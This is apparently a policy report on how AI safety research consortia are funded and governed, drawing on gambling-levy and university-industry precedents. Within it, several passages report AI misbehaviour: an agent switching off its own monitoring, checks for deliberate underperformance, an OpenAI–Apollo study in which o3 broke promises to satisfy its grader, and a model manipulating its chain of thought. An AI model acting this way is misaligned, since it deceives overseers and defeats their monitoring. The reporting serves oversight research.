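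ROBUST planned 17 joint laboratories and 170 doctoral students, with half of the students starting at the outset and half five years later. The partners work on trustworthy AI for fields such as health care, energy and logistics. A hospital has good reason to help researchers find faults in a diagnostic tool, because it would be using the tool and not selling it. ROBUST is therefore a weak test of whether a frontier developer would cooperate as willingly.

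In Britain, the public funder UK Research and Innovation pays for centres for doctoral training, which teach students in groups rather than individually under a supervisor. King's College London and Imperial College London opened one on safe and trusted AI in 2019. In 2023 the funder announced £117 million for 12 more AI centres, with only a small part of the money going to safety. One of these centres, at the University of York, focuses on keeping autonomous systems safe throughout their working lives.

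Companies act as partners to these centres and may offer placements or data, or pay part of a student's costs. The student is normally based at the university, whereas a Cifre student is employed by the company. A British student who falls out with a partner company might lose a placement but would still have a supervisor and a stipend. However, a student who is not an employee probably sees less of the company's systems.

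Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, runs an academic-led research programme, while the National Research Council, a federal agency, works on the government's priorities. This division lets academics pursue questions that ministers did not choose. The institute and CIFAR also back the Alignment Project, so some Canadian money is awarded through the British selection process.

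The effects of these programmes will not be clear for years. A Dutch doctorate normally takes four years, so the first ROBUST students should finish around 2027, and York's first students somewhat later. Their theses will show what they studied, but the French and Danish evaluations could measure careers only after several groups had graduated. Finding out whether the students become independent critics or join the developers will require tracking them well into the 2030s.

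### The companies' own fund

AI developers set up the AI Safety Fund with no government in charge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 with several charitable donors and an initial commitment of over $10 million. It operates through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the same four companies had founded that year.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports grants totalling more than $5 million to 11 organisations, an average of about $450,000 each. The fund had asked for proposals on biological and computer security, the testing of AI agents, and AI-generated content. One grantee, the California Institute of Technology, is using AI to detect biological threats that imitate natural proteins. Another, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue aims of their own.

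These are serious subjects, and Apollo's monitors could produce evidence that a sponsor's model behaves badly. They are "black box" monitors, meaning they assess an agent's actions without requiring access to its internal workings. Like the Alignment Project, the fund has chosen to support useful work that does not require companies to give outsiders access to the inside of their systems.

Government involvement affects who can hold a funder to account more than it affects the choice of research. Both funds have supported work that outsiders can do with ordinary access, and both depend partly on the same developers. But if AISI treated an applicant unfairly, a member of Parliament could question ministers about it and a journalist could request the documents, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has no such obligation to explain itself to the public.

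The schemes also overlap so much that there are fewer independent sources of support than there are schemes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help to pay for both funds and were founding members of the American consortium, as was the Frontier Model Forum. Apollo and Redwood Research also belonged to the consortium, and Redwood's head advises the Alignment Project. A safety researcher who angered one of the big developers could still apply elsewhere, but the same few companies would often be involved there.

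### Which of them are consortia in more than name?

Few of the schemes are standing arrangements in which government, companies and universities all take part.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who steers it | What outsiders can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | AISI and its panels, with some choice left to each funder | The list of 60 projects and the first papers |
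| US consortium | Members and NIST each bear their own costs | NIST | Mainly its membership and its stated aims |
| ROBUST | Dutch government, universities, companies and other partners | University researchers with their partners | Papers now, careers much later |
| UK doctoral centres | Mostly the state, with help from partners | Universities | Papers and theses |
| Canadian programme | Federal government | CIFAR and the National Research Council | The projects it selects |
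| AI Safety Fund | Companies and charitable donors | The Frontier Model Forum | The list of grants and what comes of them |

ROBUST is the closest fit to a government-funded industry-academic consortium, because government, industry and universities all contribute over ten years and do the research together. The British doctoral centres are a looser version of this model. The Alignment Project has the right mix of sponsors, but without a second round it would be a large joint grant competition rather than a standing body. The American consortium has lasted longer but is closer to an advisory network. Canada's programme is mainly public research, and the AI Safety Fund has no government partner.

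None of these consortia has yet produced evidence that would settle whether a consortium can be trusted, such as a finding that hurt a sponsor and that the sponsor accepted. The Alignment Project could be the first to have its effects properly evaluated. It funded 60 of the 101 teams it shortlisted, and the other 41 passed the same first review but received nothing. If AISI kept the panel's scores, a researcher could compare teams just above and just below the funding cutoff, much as Hünermund and colleagues did with Eurostars. With so few teams, the comparison would detect only a large effect. It would still be more informative than a list of publications, as long as someone starts following the 41 unsuccessful teams before they move on to other work.

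## Which parts of AI safety research suit a consortium?

A consortium is most useful for work that needs contributions from several companies and whose results can wait months or years. This includes developing methods for testing models, keeping shared records of incidents, running long studies of users and training researchers. Alignment theory and research on models that anyone can download need little from a company except money, so ordinary grants support them about as well. Consortia are poorly suited to testing a member's unreleased model, because those tests have to be quick, private and outside the member's control.

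### Four questions about each kind of work

If research doesn't need access only a company can give, a consortium mostly adds paperwork to something a grant could pay for. If the result could damage a member, the members should have no control over it. Work that people need within days doesn't suit a body that has to consult a board and several rival companies. If publishing the details would help someone do harm, the researchers need a trustworthy way to withhold some of them.

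| Work | Needs company access? | Could it damage a member? | How fast? | Dangerous to publish? | Best home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | No | Rarely | Years | Rarely | Public or charitable grants |
| Insides of open-weight models | No, but it needs computers | Sometimes | Months to years | Sometimes | Universities with public computers |
| Methods for testing models | Partly | Indirectly | Months | Sometimes | Consortium |
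| Tests of members' unreleased models | Yes | Yes | Days to weeks | Often, in part | State body or independent tester |
| Pooled incident data | Yes, from several companies | Yes | Hours for warnings, years for patterns | Often, in part | Consortium with a neutral keeper |
| Long-term study of users | Yes, for records of use | Yes | Years | Rarely, but the data are private | Independent institute with joint funding |
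| Training researchers | For some topics | Rarely | Months to years | Rarely | Consortium, with the university as employer |

### Theory and open-weight models

Alignment theorists study what it would mean for a system to stay under human control, and how training could bring that about. The economists whom the Alignment Project supports need time and perhaps some computing power, but no company records, and theoretical results rarely embarrass anyone. Theorists who never see a real system may spend years on a problem that engineers don't have. Occasional conversations with engineers would prevent this and don't require a joint institution.

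An open-weight model is one whose internal parameters anyone can download. Researchers can inspect and retrain it, and trace which parts of it produce an answer. Other teams can easily check the results by repeating the work on the same files, and no company can take back the copies that researchers already have. However, a finding about an open model may not hold for a stronger closed one. A developer could help by running the academics' finished method on its own model and reporting the results, which would require only a small agreement. Some results would need careful handling, because showing where a model's safeguards are also shows how to remove them.

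### Work that several companies could share

Testing methods are probably the best match for a consortium. Every developer has to test its models, and a common method lets outsiders compare the results. AI has so far been little help in designing such methods. METR asked models to devise new evaluations, and its staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, so people may not remain better at this work for long.

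A method that finds more faults would hurt all the members to some extent, so they could accept it more easily than a bad result for one company. They might all prefer a lenient method, though, so they should lend models for trials and leave the choice of method to others. Researchers can safely publish most of this work, but not always the exact test questions. If a developer trains a model on those questions, even by accident, a high score will mean little. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that some of METR's tasks are private, so when METR tests an open model, it needs a host that retains none of the data.

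Incident data are valuable mainly when companies combine them. A developer that sees one agent switch off its own monitoring might blame a bug. If five developers each reported such a case, they would have reason to look for a common cause. Getting developers to report is difficult, however. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' activity on the German website before it came to light in September 2026.

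American aviation has dealt with a similar reluctance since 1976 by letting pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which can't punish them, instead of to the regulator that licenses them. A neutral body that collects AI incident reports could likewise remove company names, warn every developer about an urgent flaw and publish the patterns later. Confidential reporting would have to supplement any legal duty to report serious harm, or companies could use it to hide that harm.

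Some studies of users require years of follow-up as well as access. Finding out whether people who confide in a chatbot are lonelier two years later, for example, takes two years. Joint funding could ease the shortage of money that often keeps academics from such work. Bo and colleagues also found that technical researchers tend to value studies of people less than researchers in other disciplines do. A panel of computer scientists might therefore reject these studies even without pressure from a sponsor.

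Volunteers can reduce the access problem by exporting their chatbot conversations and giving them to researchers. The researchers would still need the company to tell them when it changed the model, or they could mistake the effect of an update for a change in the users. Because the findings could badly hurt a member, it should commit its money at the start. Otherwise it could withdraw in the second year, before there was anything to publish.

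### Unreleased models and the state's access to them

Outsiders depend most on a company when they test an unreleased model. METR evaluated GPT-5 before OpenAI released it, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two kinds of help that customers would not have had. An automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

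These tests leave little time for committee decisions. METR's standard evaluation involves around 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, and by then the developer may be eager to launch. The French committee that approves Cifre doctorates meets only once a month. Test results are also commercially sensitive, because a bad result could delay a product and a clear description of a new ability could help competitors in the same consortium copy it.

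A government institute avoids some of these problems because it doesn't sell models. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after release. That autumn the US institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its public release. These arrangements are useful but voluntary, so a company could withdraw.

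European Union law goes further. The AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. The Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it may not help much with models still in the laboratory.

Public bodies also draw on outside experts such as METR, which is working with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR gets its access to developers' systems from the developers themselves, so a government that relies on METR also depends on those developers to some extent. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for the companies' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. Inspectors with that authority would be better placed to test unreleased models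 than any group that the developers could leave.

### What Apollo could do with OpenAI's help

A researcher who needs one company's systems can also approach that company directly. In July 2026, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study of whether training teaches models to seek high scores from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. A model that seeks high scores behaves identically to one that seeks to do what its developer intended, as long as the grader rewards the right things. The study found a way to distinguish them.

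Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that follows its grader should break the promise more often after training on the first set, and one that follows its developer should break it more often after training on the second.

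| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage of training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later stage of training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The models were successive versions from the training of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The later version followed the grader much more closely, and this tendency also rose on average across 14 coding tests, though not equally in all of them. The released o3 might not have broken its promises as often, because it had further training.

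The main finding depended on intermediate versions of o3, which showed the behaviour growing and which the team also had to retrain. Only OpenAI had these versions, so outsiders could question the finished model but couldn't repeat this part of the study. They could repeat the part that Højmark and colleagues did on gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. Training that model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

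The study had limited independence because researchers from both organisations wrote it. As authors, OpenAI's staff had a say in the paper, whatever the two organisations had agreed about publication. It is good joint research, but not an outside check on OpenAI. OpenAI deserves some credit for co-authoring a paper that describes its own model's behaviour as "a clear alignment failure". But o3 had been on the market since April 2025, and a fault in an old model's training is much easier to admit than one in a model about to go on sale.

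Access to current work can come with heavier restrictions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

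A consortium would probably make that problem worse. Anthropic could show METR its research methods because METR doesn't build competing models, whereas a consortium might include OpenAI and Google. A direct agreement between one company and an independent group is likely to allow a closer look at that company's secrets.

A consortium could help by repeating a study like Apollo's. A team with no authors from the companies could run the same procedure on training versions of models from several developers, with each developer letting the team work on its premises. That would show whether the problem was specific to o3. It would also prevent one developer from deciding alone which outsiders could examine the models.

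### A thousandfold within one doctorate

Joint research often takes years, and AI systems change a great deal in that time. METR measures their progress with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a success rate of 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

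If task length doubles about every 3.6 months, it doubles ten times during a three-year doctorate, growing by a factor of 1,024. In METR's original data, it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 35 over the same three years.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | What 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|
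| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10 | 1,024 times | About 14 years of one person's work |
| 7 months (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 5.1 | 35 times | About six months |
| 12 months (invented slowdown) | 3 | 8 times | About five weeks |

This illustrates how long three years is in AI, but it isn't a forecast. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put growth in early 2026 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It hadn't slowed by November, but that doesn't guarantee the same pace through 2029. It is also unclear what a 14-year task would be. Work on that scale normally involves many people, and METR could hardly time one person working on a task for 14 years.

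Even a correct figure would not mean that models had become a thousand times more capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that lengthening the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's standard tasks are also tidier than most research, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them.

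Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because real tasks may be vague or even impossible, but the gap is a good reason not to plan a research programme around the thousandfold figure.

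Even the slower trends make it hard to choose a thesis topic. A study of whether one safeguard works in one model will be out of date well before the student defends the thesis. General techniques can also become obsolete. Developers look for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, but Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on this was "progressively diminishing". Kahn explains that GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its chain of thought, and that some models can complete complex tasks without producing one. A student who had started a thesis on this technique a year earlier might now need a new plan.

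Questions about people, how training shapes behaviour, and how to design a fair test stay relevant longer. Researchers can use much the same procedure to test whether training has taught each successor to o3 to please its grader. A doctoral student could repeat one such measurement on each new model for three years, and the series would probably be more useful than any single result. The contract would have to guarantee access to whichever model was current, since a model named at the start would soon be outdated.

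Selection and review also take time. The Alignment Project announced its awards more than six months after it opened, during which the length of tasks AI can complete would nearly double twice at METR's latest rate. The Health Effects Institute took 39 months from Harvard's offer of data to the published reanalysis. That would be acceptable for a dispute about whether chatbots harm teenagers over several years, but too slow to help decide whether to release a model next month.

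Training students is still a reasonable job for a consortium, because they need both real systems and supervisors who don't work for the developer. The university should employ them, since a developer's salary would tie them to one company from the start, and most graduates of industrial doctorates go to companies anyway. Shorter fellowships of six to 12 months would also make sense, because OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a student who starts a three-year doctorate in autumn 2027 won't finish until 2030.

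### If AI does much of the research

Companies join consortia partly to get cheaper research and to recruit, and AI agents could weaken both reasons. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which isn't necessarily as productive as a person's day. A company with that much automated help has less reason to take on a doctoral student as cheap labour.

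The agents still need people. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up very little of what agents produced. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failing 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. METR's study at Anthropic nevertheless suggests a large overall effect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study's central estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to three times, and AI probably responsible for most of the increase.

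Computing power is likely to matter more as labour becomes less scarce. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. At $600 a day, the yearly state subsidy for a Cifre student would last about five working weeks. The Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000 would last one researcher about 1,000 days, with nothing left for a salary. A consortium that paid only for people would leave them short of computing power, so free use of members' models could be worth more to academics than cash.

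A shortage of computing is less certain to hold research back. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting a computing limit, though one could still appear later. OpenAI also thinks computing may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Academics already face a shortage because they start with much less computing.

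Access to developers' records would also become more important. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack already relied on AI to get through the records. A small university group could soon do the same, and how many researchers it can afford will matter less than whether a developer lets it see the records. This strengthens the case for a consortium that can obtain such records over one that mainly supplies staff.

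Trusted judgement may be the hardest thing to replace. Chesterman and Loy warn that AI makes it much easier to produce text, images and data that hide poor research practice. If a developer's agents can write a hundred safety studies in a week, a regulator will need someone with no stake in the answer to decide which ones to believe. Universities could do this even if they ran few experiments themselves, but they would need the original data and enough computing power to repeat the most important experiments.

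Academics would probably use AI for much of this checking, and the best agent might come from the company whose model they were checking. That agent could miss the same faults as the model, especially if the developer had trained both in similar ways. A consortium with several developers could reduce this risk by having agents from different companies examine the same evidence, alongside an open-weight model that no member can alter. People would then closely review the cases where the agents disagreed and a random sample of those where they agreed.

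## What rules would keep an AI safety consortium independent?

The most important rules would stop sponsors from withdrawing money or access when they dislike a result. Companies would have to commit the money and access before anyone knew the findings, an independent panel would choose the projects, and researchers could publish after a short review. A compulsory levy is the most secure source of money. Britain has had one for gambling since 2025, but it doesn't make companies share their data, and it gives the government more control over the research. All these rules have drawbacks, and some developers would probably refuse to join a consortium that adopted them.

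### Three ways to raise the money

| Source of money | Who sets the amount | What an unhappy company can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gifts | Each company | Stop paying, or pay someone else | Too uncertain for long studies |
| Pooled commitments for several years | The members, by contract | Leave when the contract ends | Companies that never sign pay nothing |
| Compulsory levy | Parliament or ministers | Lobby to change the law | The government controls the money |

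A company that funds a consortium voluntarily can punish researchers for a finding by withdrawing its money, without breaking any agreement. A five-year commitment removes that threat until renewal approaches, while a levy removes it for as long as the law stays in force.

British gambling companies used to choose how much they gave to research, education or treatment, because their licences required a contribution but did not set an amount. The Advisory Board for Safer Gambling's *Advice to the Gambling Commission on a statutory levy* reports that ten companies supplied 63% of the donations to GambleAware, the main charity, in 2019–20. The median donation was £250, and some companies gave £10. In June 2020 the industry's trade body announced that £100 million promised to one committee would go to GambleAware instead. The Advisory Board thought this change showed why people worried about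 the industry's influence.

Larger donations from gambling operators did not end the distrust. Contributions rose from about £10 million in 2019 to about £50 million in 2023, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy* (2024), mainly because the biggest operators agreed to pay more. Yet in March 2022 NHS England announced that it would stop accepting the money, worth about £1.2 million a year to its clinics, because the payments were voluntary. Parallel Parliament's *Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators* (2023) records that some researchers also refused it. AI developers could likewise give five times as much to safety research and still be distrusted.

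### Britain's gambling levy

Since April 2025, UK gambling operators have had to pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is what they keep after paying out winnings. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists rates of 1.1% for online operators, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, 0.2% for bingo halls, and 0.1% for several smaller categories. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

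UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) awards most of the research money, and the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, directs the rest. The research share for 2025–26 was £22.1 million, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre*. Operators owe the same percentage the following year even if they object to a study.

The levy has already increased the amount of research. By August 2026 UKRI listed a national research centre, 19 partnerships and about 30 rapid reviews of existing evidence. The Advisory Board had found only 22 gambling studies funded by the research councils between 2006 and about 2020, compared with 540 on alcohol. Many of the new projects are small, since the rapid reviews could receive at most £50,000 each. It is too early to judge the projects' quality. The government expects to complete its first formal review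 of the levy by 2030, according to the Department for Culture, Media & Sport's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024).

The argument about industry influence continued after the levy. UKRI's first call for a research centre required partnerships with outside organisations and gave industry as one example. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) reports that campaigners also objected to the research themes. They feared there would be more studies of what is wrong with gamblers and too few of advertising and addictive products. UKRI revised the details seven times in under two months and said it did not require anyone to work with gambling companies. The reviews it later funded cover both subjects. Some examine sleep or neurodivergence, and others examine marketing restrictions,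 sports sponsorship and the commercial causes of harm.

The current rules, in UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants*, bar companies that pay the gambling levy from receiving its research money or adding their own. UKRI also does not expect the researchers it funds to take money from these companies at the same time. Researchers may deal with a gambling company only with prior approval and for a specific purpose, such as obtaining its data, and the company cannot be a co-author.

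An AI consortium couldn't treat contact with companies as an exception, because access to their systems would be its main purpose. It could still accept a developer's data while refusing the developer's money and co-authorship. Papers like the one Apollo Research wrote with OpenAI would then have to be written outside the consortium.

A similar levy on AI would not need to be large. Research receives a fifth of the gambling levy, so an online operator contributes about 0.22% of its yield to research. At that rate, a hypothetical AI developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay $44 million a year. Choosing what to tax needs more care. New Zealand bases its gambling levy partly on how many people seek treatment, so companies that do more harm pay more. Charging AI developers by the number of incidents they report would reward them for reporting fewer, even though it would seem equally fair.

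### A proposed fund for testing AI

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed that each developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common AI Assessment Fund. They estimated that each company would pay $10 million to $50 million. Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI, two non-profits that work on AI risks.

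The fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the people who assess a model. Koivula and Tlaie compare the present situation to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would switch to assessing a different company after a set period, and could report interference through a protected channel. The fund would penalise companies that retaliated.

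This would break the direct financial link between a developer and its assessors, at a price the developer would barely notice. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, provide the first money and bring the founding members together, so the companies under assessment would help decide how the fund began. They do not propose a law to make companies pay. An assessor would still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. If only three groups in the world can test such a model properly, rotation will soon return each group to a company it already knows.

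### Who chooses the projects and checks the results

The Canadian Association of University Teachers' *Guiding Principles for University Collaborations* (2012) would have projects chosen by a committee of impartial reviewers, controlled by academics. The reviewers could not profit from the agreement or its sponsors. These rules are stricter than the Alignment Project's, which let each funder apply its own criteria.

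The drawback is that academics may choose questions that interest other academics, and developers may then ignore the answers. Developers could reduce this risk by suggesting topics in public and telling the panel whether a project is technically feasible, without voting.

Even an independent panel can only choose among the proposals it receives, so the wording of the call matters too. If a call is for research on why some people become dependent on chatbots, most applicants will propose studies of those people, and few will propose studying whether developers design chatbots to encourage dependence. The consortium could publish a draft of each call, which might have spared UKRI some of its seven revisions. It could also reserve perhaps a third of its budget for questions that researchers propose themselves.

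A separate committee would then review the finished work, as at the Health Effects Institute. The committee would have to examine how the researchers arrived at their design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company can try several designs in private and publicly register only the one most likely to give the answer it wants. Reviewers would miss this unless they asked for the trial runs. A thorough review can take months, so researchers would need to be free to publish results first, clearly labelled as preliminary.

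### A clause on the right to publish

A contract could protect publication in a few sentences of plain English:

> Researchers will send each paper to every sponsor, including the government, 21 days before they publish it. Sponsors may comment on anything, but the researchers decide whether to make changes. A sponsor may ask for a deletion only if the passage would help someone build a weapon capable of mass harm, reveal a security flaw that nobody has fixed, or identify a private person. The sponsor must name the passage and the danger in writing within the 21 days, or it loses the right to object. If the researchers disagree, an arbiter who does not work for any sponsor will decide within seven days. The arbiter may remove dangerous details but not the finding itself, and will set a date for restoring anything removed because of a security flaw. The paper will mark each deletion and give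 the reason.

This clause allows a delay of at most 28 days. Under it, METR would have published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol at least 41 days before OpenAI released a newer model, compared with nine days before under a 60-day delay. The restoration date matters because a developer could otherwise keep a finding secret by never fixing the flaw.

Ordinary university contracts are looser. UIDP, a body that brings American universities and companies together, says university policies generally let companies comment on a paper and delay it for a "reasonable period" while they apply for patents. The length of that period is open to negotiation, and survey evidence suggests that senior researchers get better terms than junior ones, so a fixed number of days would help students most.

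The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) spent four years on its own recommendations. Its *Report on Academy-Industry Relationships Published in Book Form* describes advice on protecting the freedom to publish, handling conflicts of interest and settling grievances. The association also concluded that government and charitable grants raise the same problems as company money. The clause follows that reasoning by giving ministries no more power than companies. A university would usually handle a grievance itself, but the clause sends disputes to an outsider because a university that hopes for another grant from the same sponsor is not a neutral judge.

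Companies would object mainly that the clause does not mention trade secrets. A developer could protect most of its secrets by listing, before the research starts, the designs that researchers may describe only in general terms. The list could not include test results or failure rates. Some secrets would still come up unexpectedly, and a cautious developer might respond by showing researchers less. The arbiter would also make mistakes. Publishing a dangerous detail is harder to undo than delaying it, so in doubtful cases the arbiter would do better to withhold the detail temporarily and let the rest of the paper be published.

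### Access to models and to old tests

Even researchers with secure funding depend on the developer for access, which it can refuse or cut off. In a submission to the US government, Benesch, Geurkink and colleagues (2022) complained that technology companies had revoked the access of people who studied them with their own tools and accounts. An access agreement would therefore need to cover current and future models, set a deadline for answering requests, and require the developer to report any change it makes during a study.

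The rules would also need to cover the developer's own tests, including the ones that went badly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a paper by Facebook employees that found hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts, but they know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. Without a full list of what Facebook tried, outsiders cannot tell whether it found a reliable remedy or published the one attempt that happened to work.

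But a company that has to share its records may decide to keep fewer of them. Four Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets. They also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. An access agreement for AI could guard against missing records by listing tests that every developer must run and requiring them to keep the results.

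Enforcement is difficult. A developer could pay a deposit and lose it if it refused the access it had promised. But a company that expects a bad result to delay a major product might give up even a $50 million deposit. A law with larger penalties would work better, as long as the government was willing to enforce it.

### Declaring interests, changing jobs and leaving

Disclosure is the least burdensome of these rules. UKRI (2026) asks people in its gambling programme to declare shares, memberships, consultancy and funding from gambling bodies, along with personal connections that might look like a conflict. An AI consortium would especially have to ask about unsold shares. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time, so a former employee could be testing a model while owning part of the company that made it. They could still give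 technical advice but should not judge that company's results.

It is harder to decide how long people must wait after taking a company's money. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, told Times Higher Education that five years was good practice in research on harmful industries. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that a ban would exclude almost every established gambling researcher, because they had received money from GambleAware. He also said that some good psychologists had avoided the field because industry money might damage their reputations.

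Both arguments apply to AI, where many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer. A reasonable compromise would be to bar the arbiter and the people who choose projects from working for a developer for two years before and after they serve. Ordinary researchers would only have to declare their past funding and jobs. The restriction would put off some good candidates, so the consortium would have to pay its arbiter well.

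A sponsor's departure can do the most damage just after an awkward finding, but a reserve could cover the lost payments for a while. If four developers each pay £5 million a year and the consortium spends £18 million of the £20 million, it will have saved £10 million after five years, enough to replace one developer's payments for two years. Saving means fewer projects at first, and some sponsors will dislike leaving money unspent. The consortium could not save up access to future models, but its rules could require a departing developer to give a year's notice, publish its reasons and keep a frozen copy of each model available until current studies end.

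Britain's switch from voluntary payments to a gambling levy in April 2025 shows why such a transition needs planning. Some charities still needed help a year later, when the government "rapidly established" a temporary fund for them, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m in* (2026).

### Protecting the research from government

A minister trying to persuade a developer to build a data centre will not welcome a study finding that the developer's latest model is unsafe. New governments also bring new priorities, as members of the American consortium learned in 2025.

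A levy can increase the government's influence. The Department for Culture, Media & Sport says that ministers set the gambling levy's strategic direction and that the Treasury must approve spending. UKRI chooses the research projects, and Murray (2025), then a culture minister, confirmed that funding decisions belong to the appropriate public bodies. This separation helps, but the government can still change the share that goes to research. An AI levy would better protect research independence if the law fixed that share for several years and required ministers to publish any instructions they gave.

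Staggered appointments would make sudden changes to the board harder. If a board had nine members on six-year terms, with three terms ending every two years, a new government could usually fill only three places in its first two years. It would have to keep its predecessor's other appointees, including any bad ones.

Secrecy on security grounds is harder to limit, since officials can use it to hide embarrassment as well as danger. The draft clause would let officials, like companies, withhold material only because of the same three dangers, with an arbiter cleared to read secret material. Security agencies might then refuse to share anything. It may be better to keep classified work in a state institute and let the consortium work only on material it can eventually publish.

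The state institute also needs some protection. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argued that Parliament should make what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) independent by law, with freedom over its operations and limited political control. It would remain a technical body and leave enforcement to regulators. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper but did not necessarily endorse all of it.

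According to the paper, Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to become independent but never did, which made it less effective. The paper suggests the National Data Guardian as a better model. The Guardian is independent of the health department by law and issues guidance but has no regulatory powers. AISI, by contrast, is still part of the science ministry.

Legal independence would make it harder for a minister to suppress a report or quietly close the institute, but it would not stop a minister from cutting the budget. The institute may also benefit from its current position, which makes it easier to work with security agencies and to warn ministers quickly. On balance, the case for a law is good, provided it also covers the budget, the appointment of the director and the right to publish. An independent AISI could then run the consortium's selection panel with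 less suspicion that it was doing ministers a favour.

### Would developers agree?

Many developers would prefer not to join on these terms, but a levy would let the government collect their money without their consent. Gambling companies accepted a levy fairly calmly. Before it became law, Michael Dugher, the head of their trade body, said he was "relaxed" about it because his members were already paying, according to PoliticsHome. Developers that already fund safety research might also welcome a levy that makes their rivals pay.

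The Tony Blair Institute warned Britain to be realistic, because most AI development happens elsewhere and a rule that only delays a model's release in Britain does little for safety. A consortium backed by several large countries would have more power to bargain with developers for access. In return, it could spare them repeated tests. The institute also suggests that Britain need not repeat public-safety tests that a partner country has already done. If governments accepted one set of results, a developer might prefer a single strict consortium to five separate inspections.

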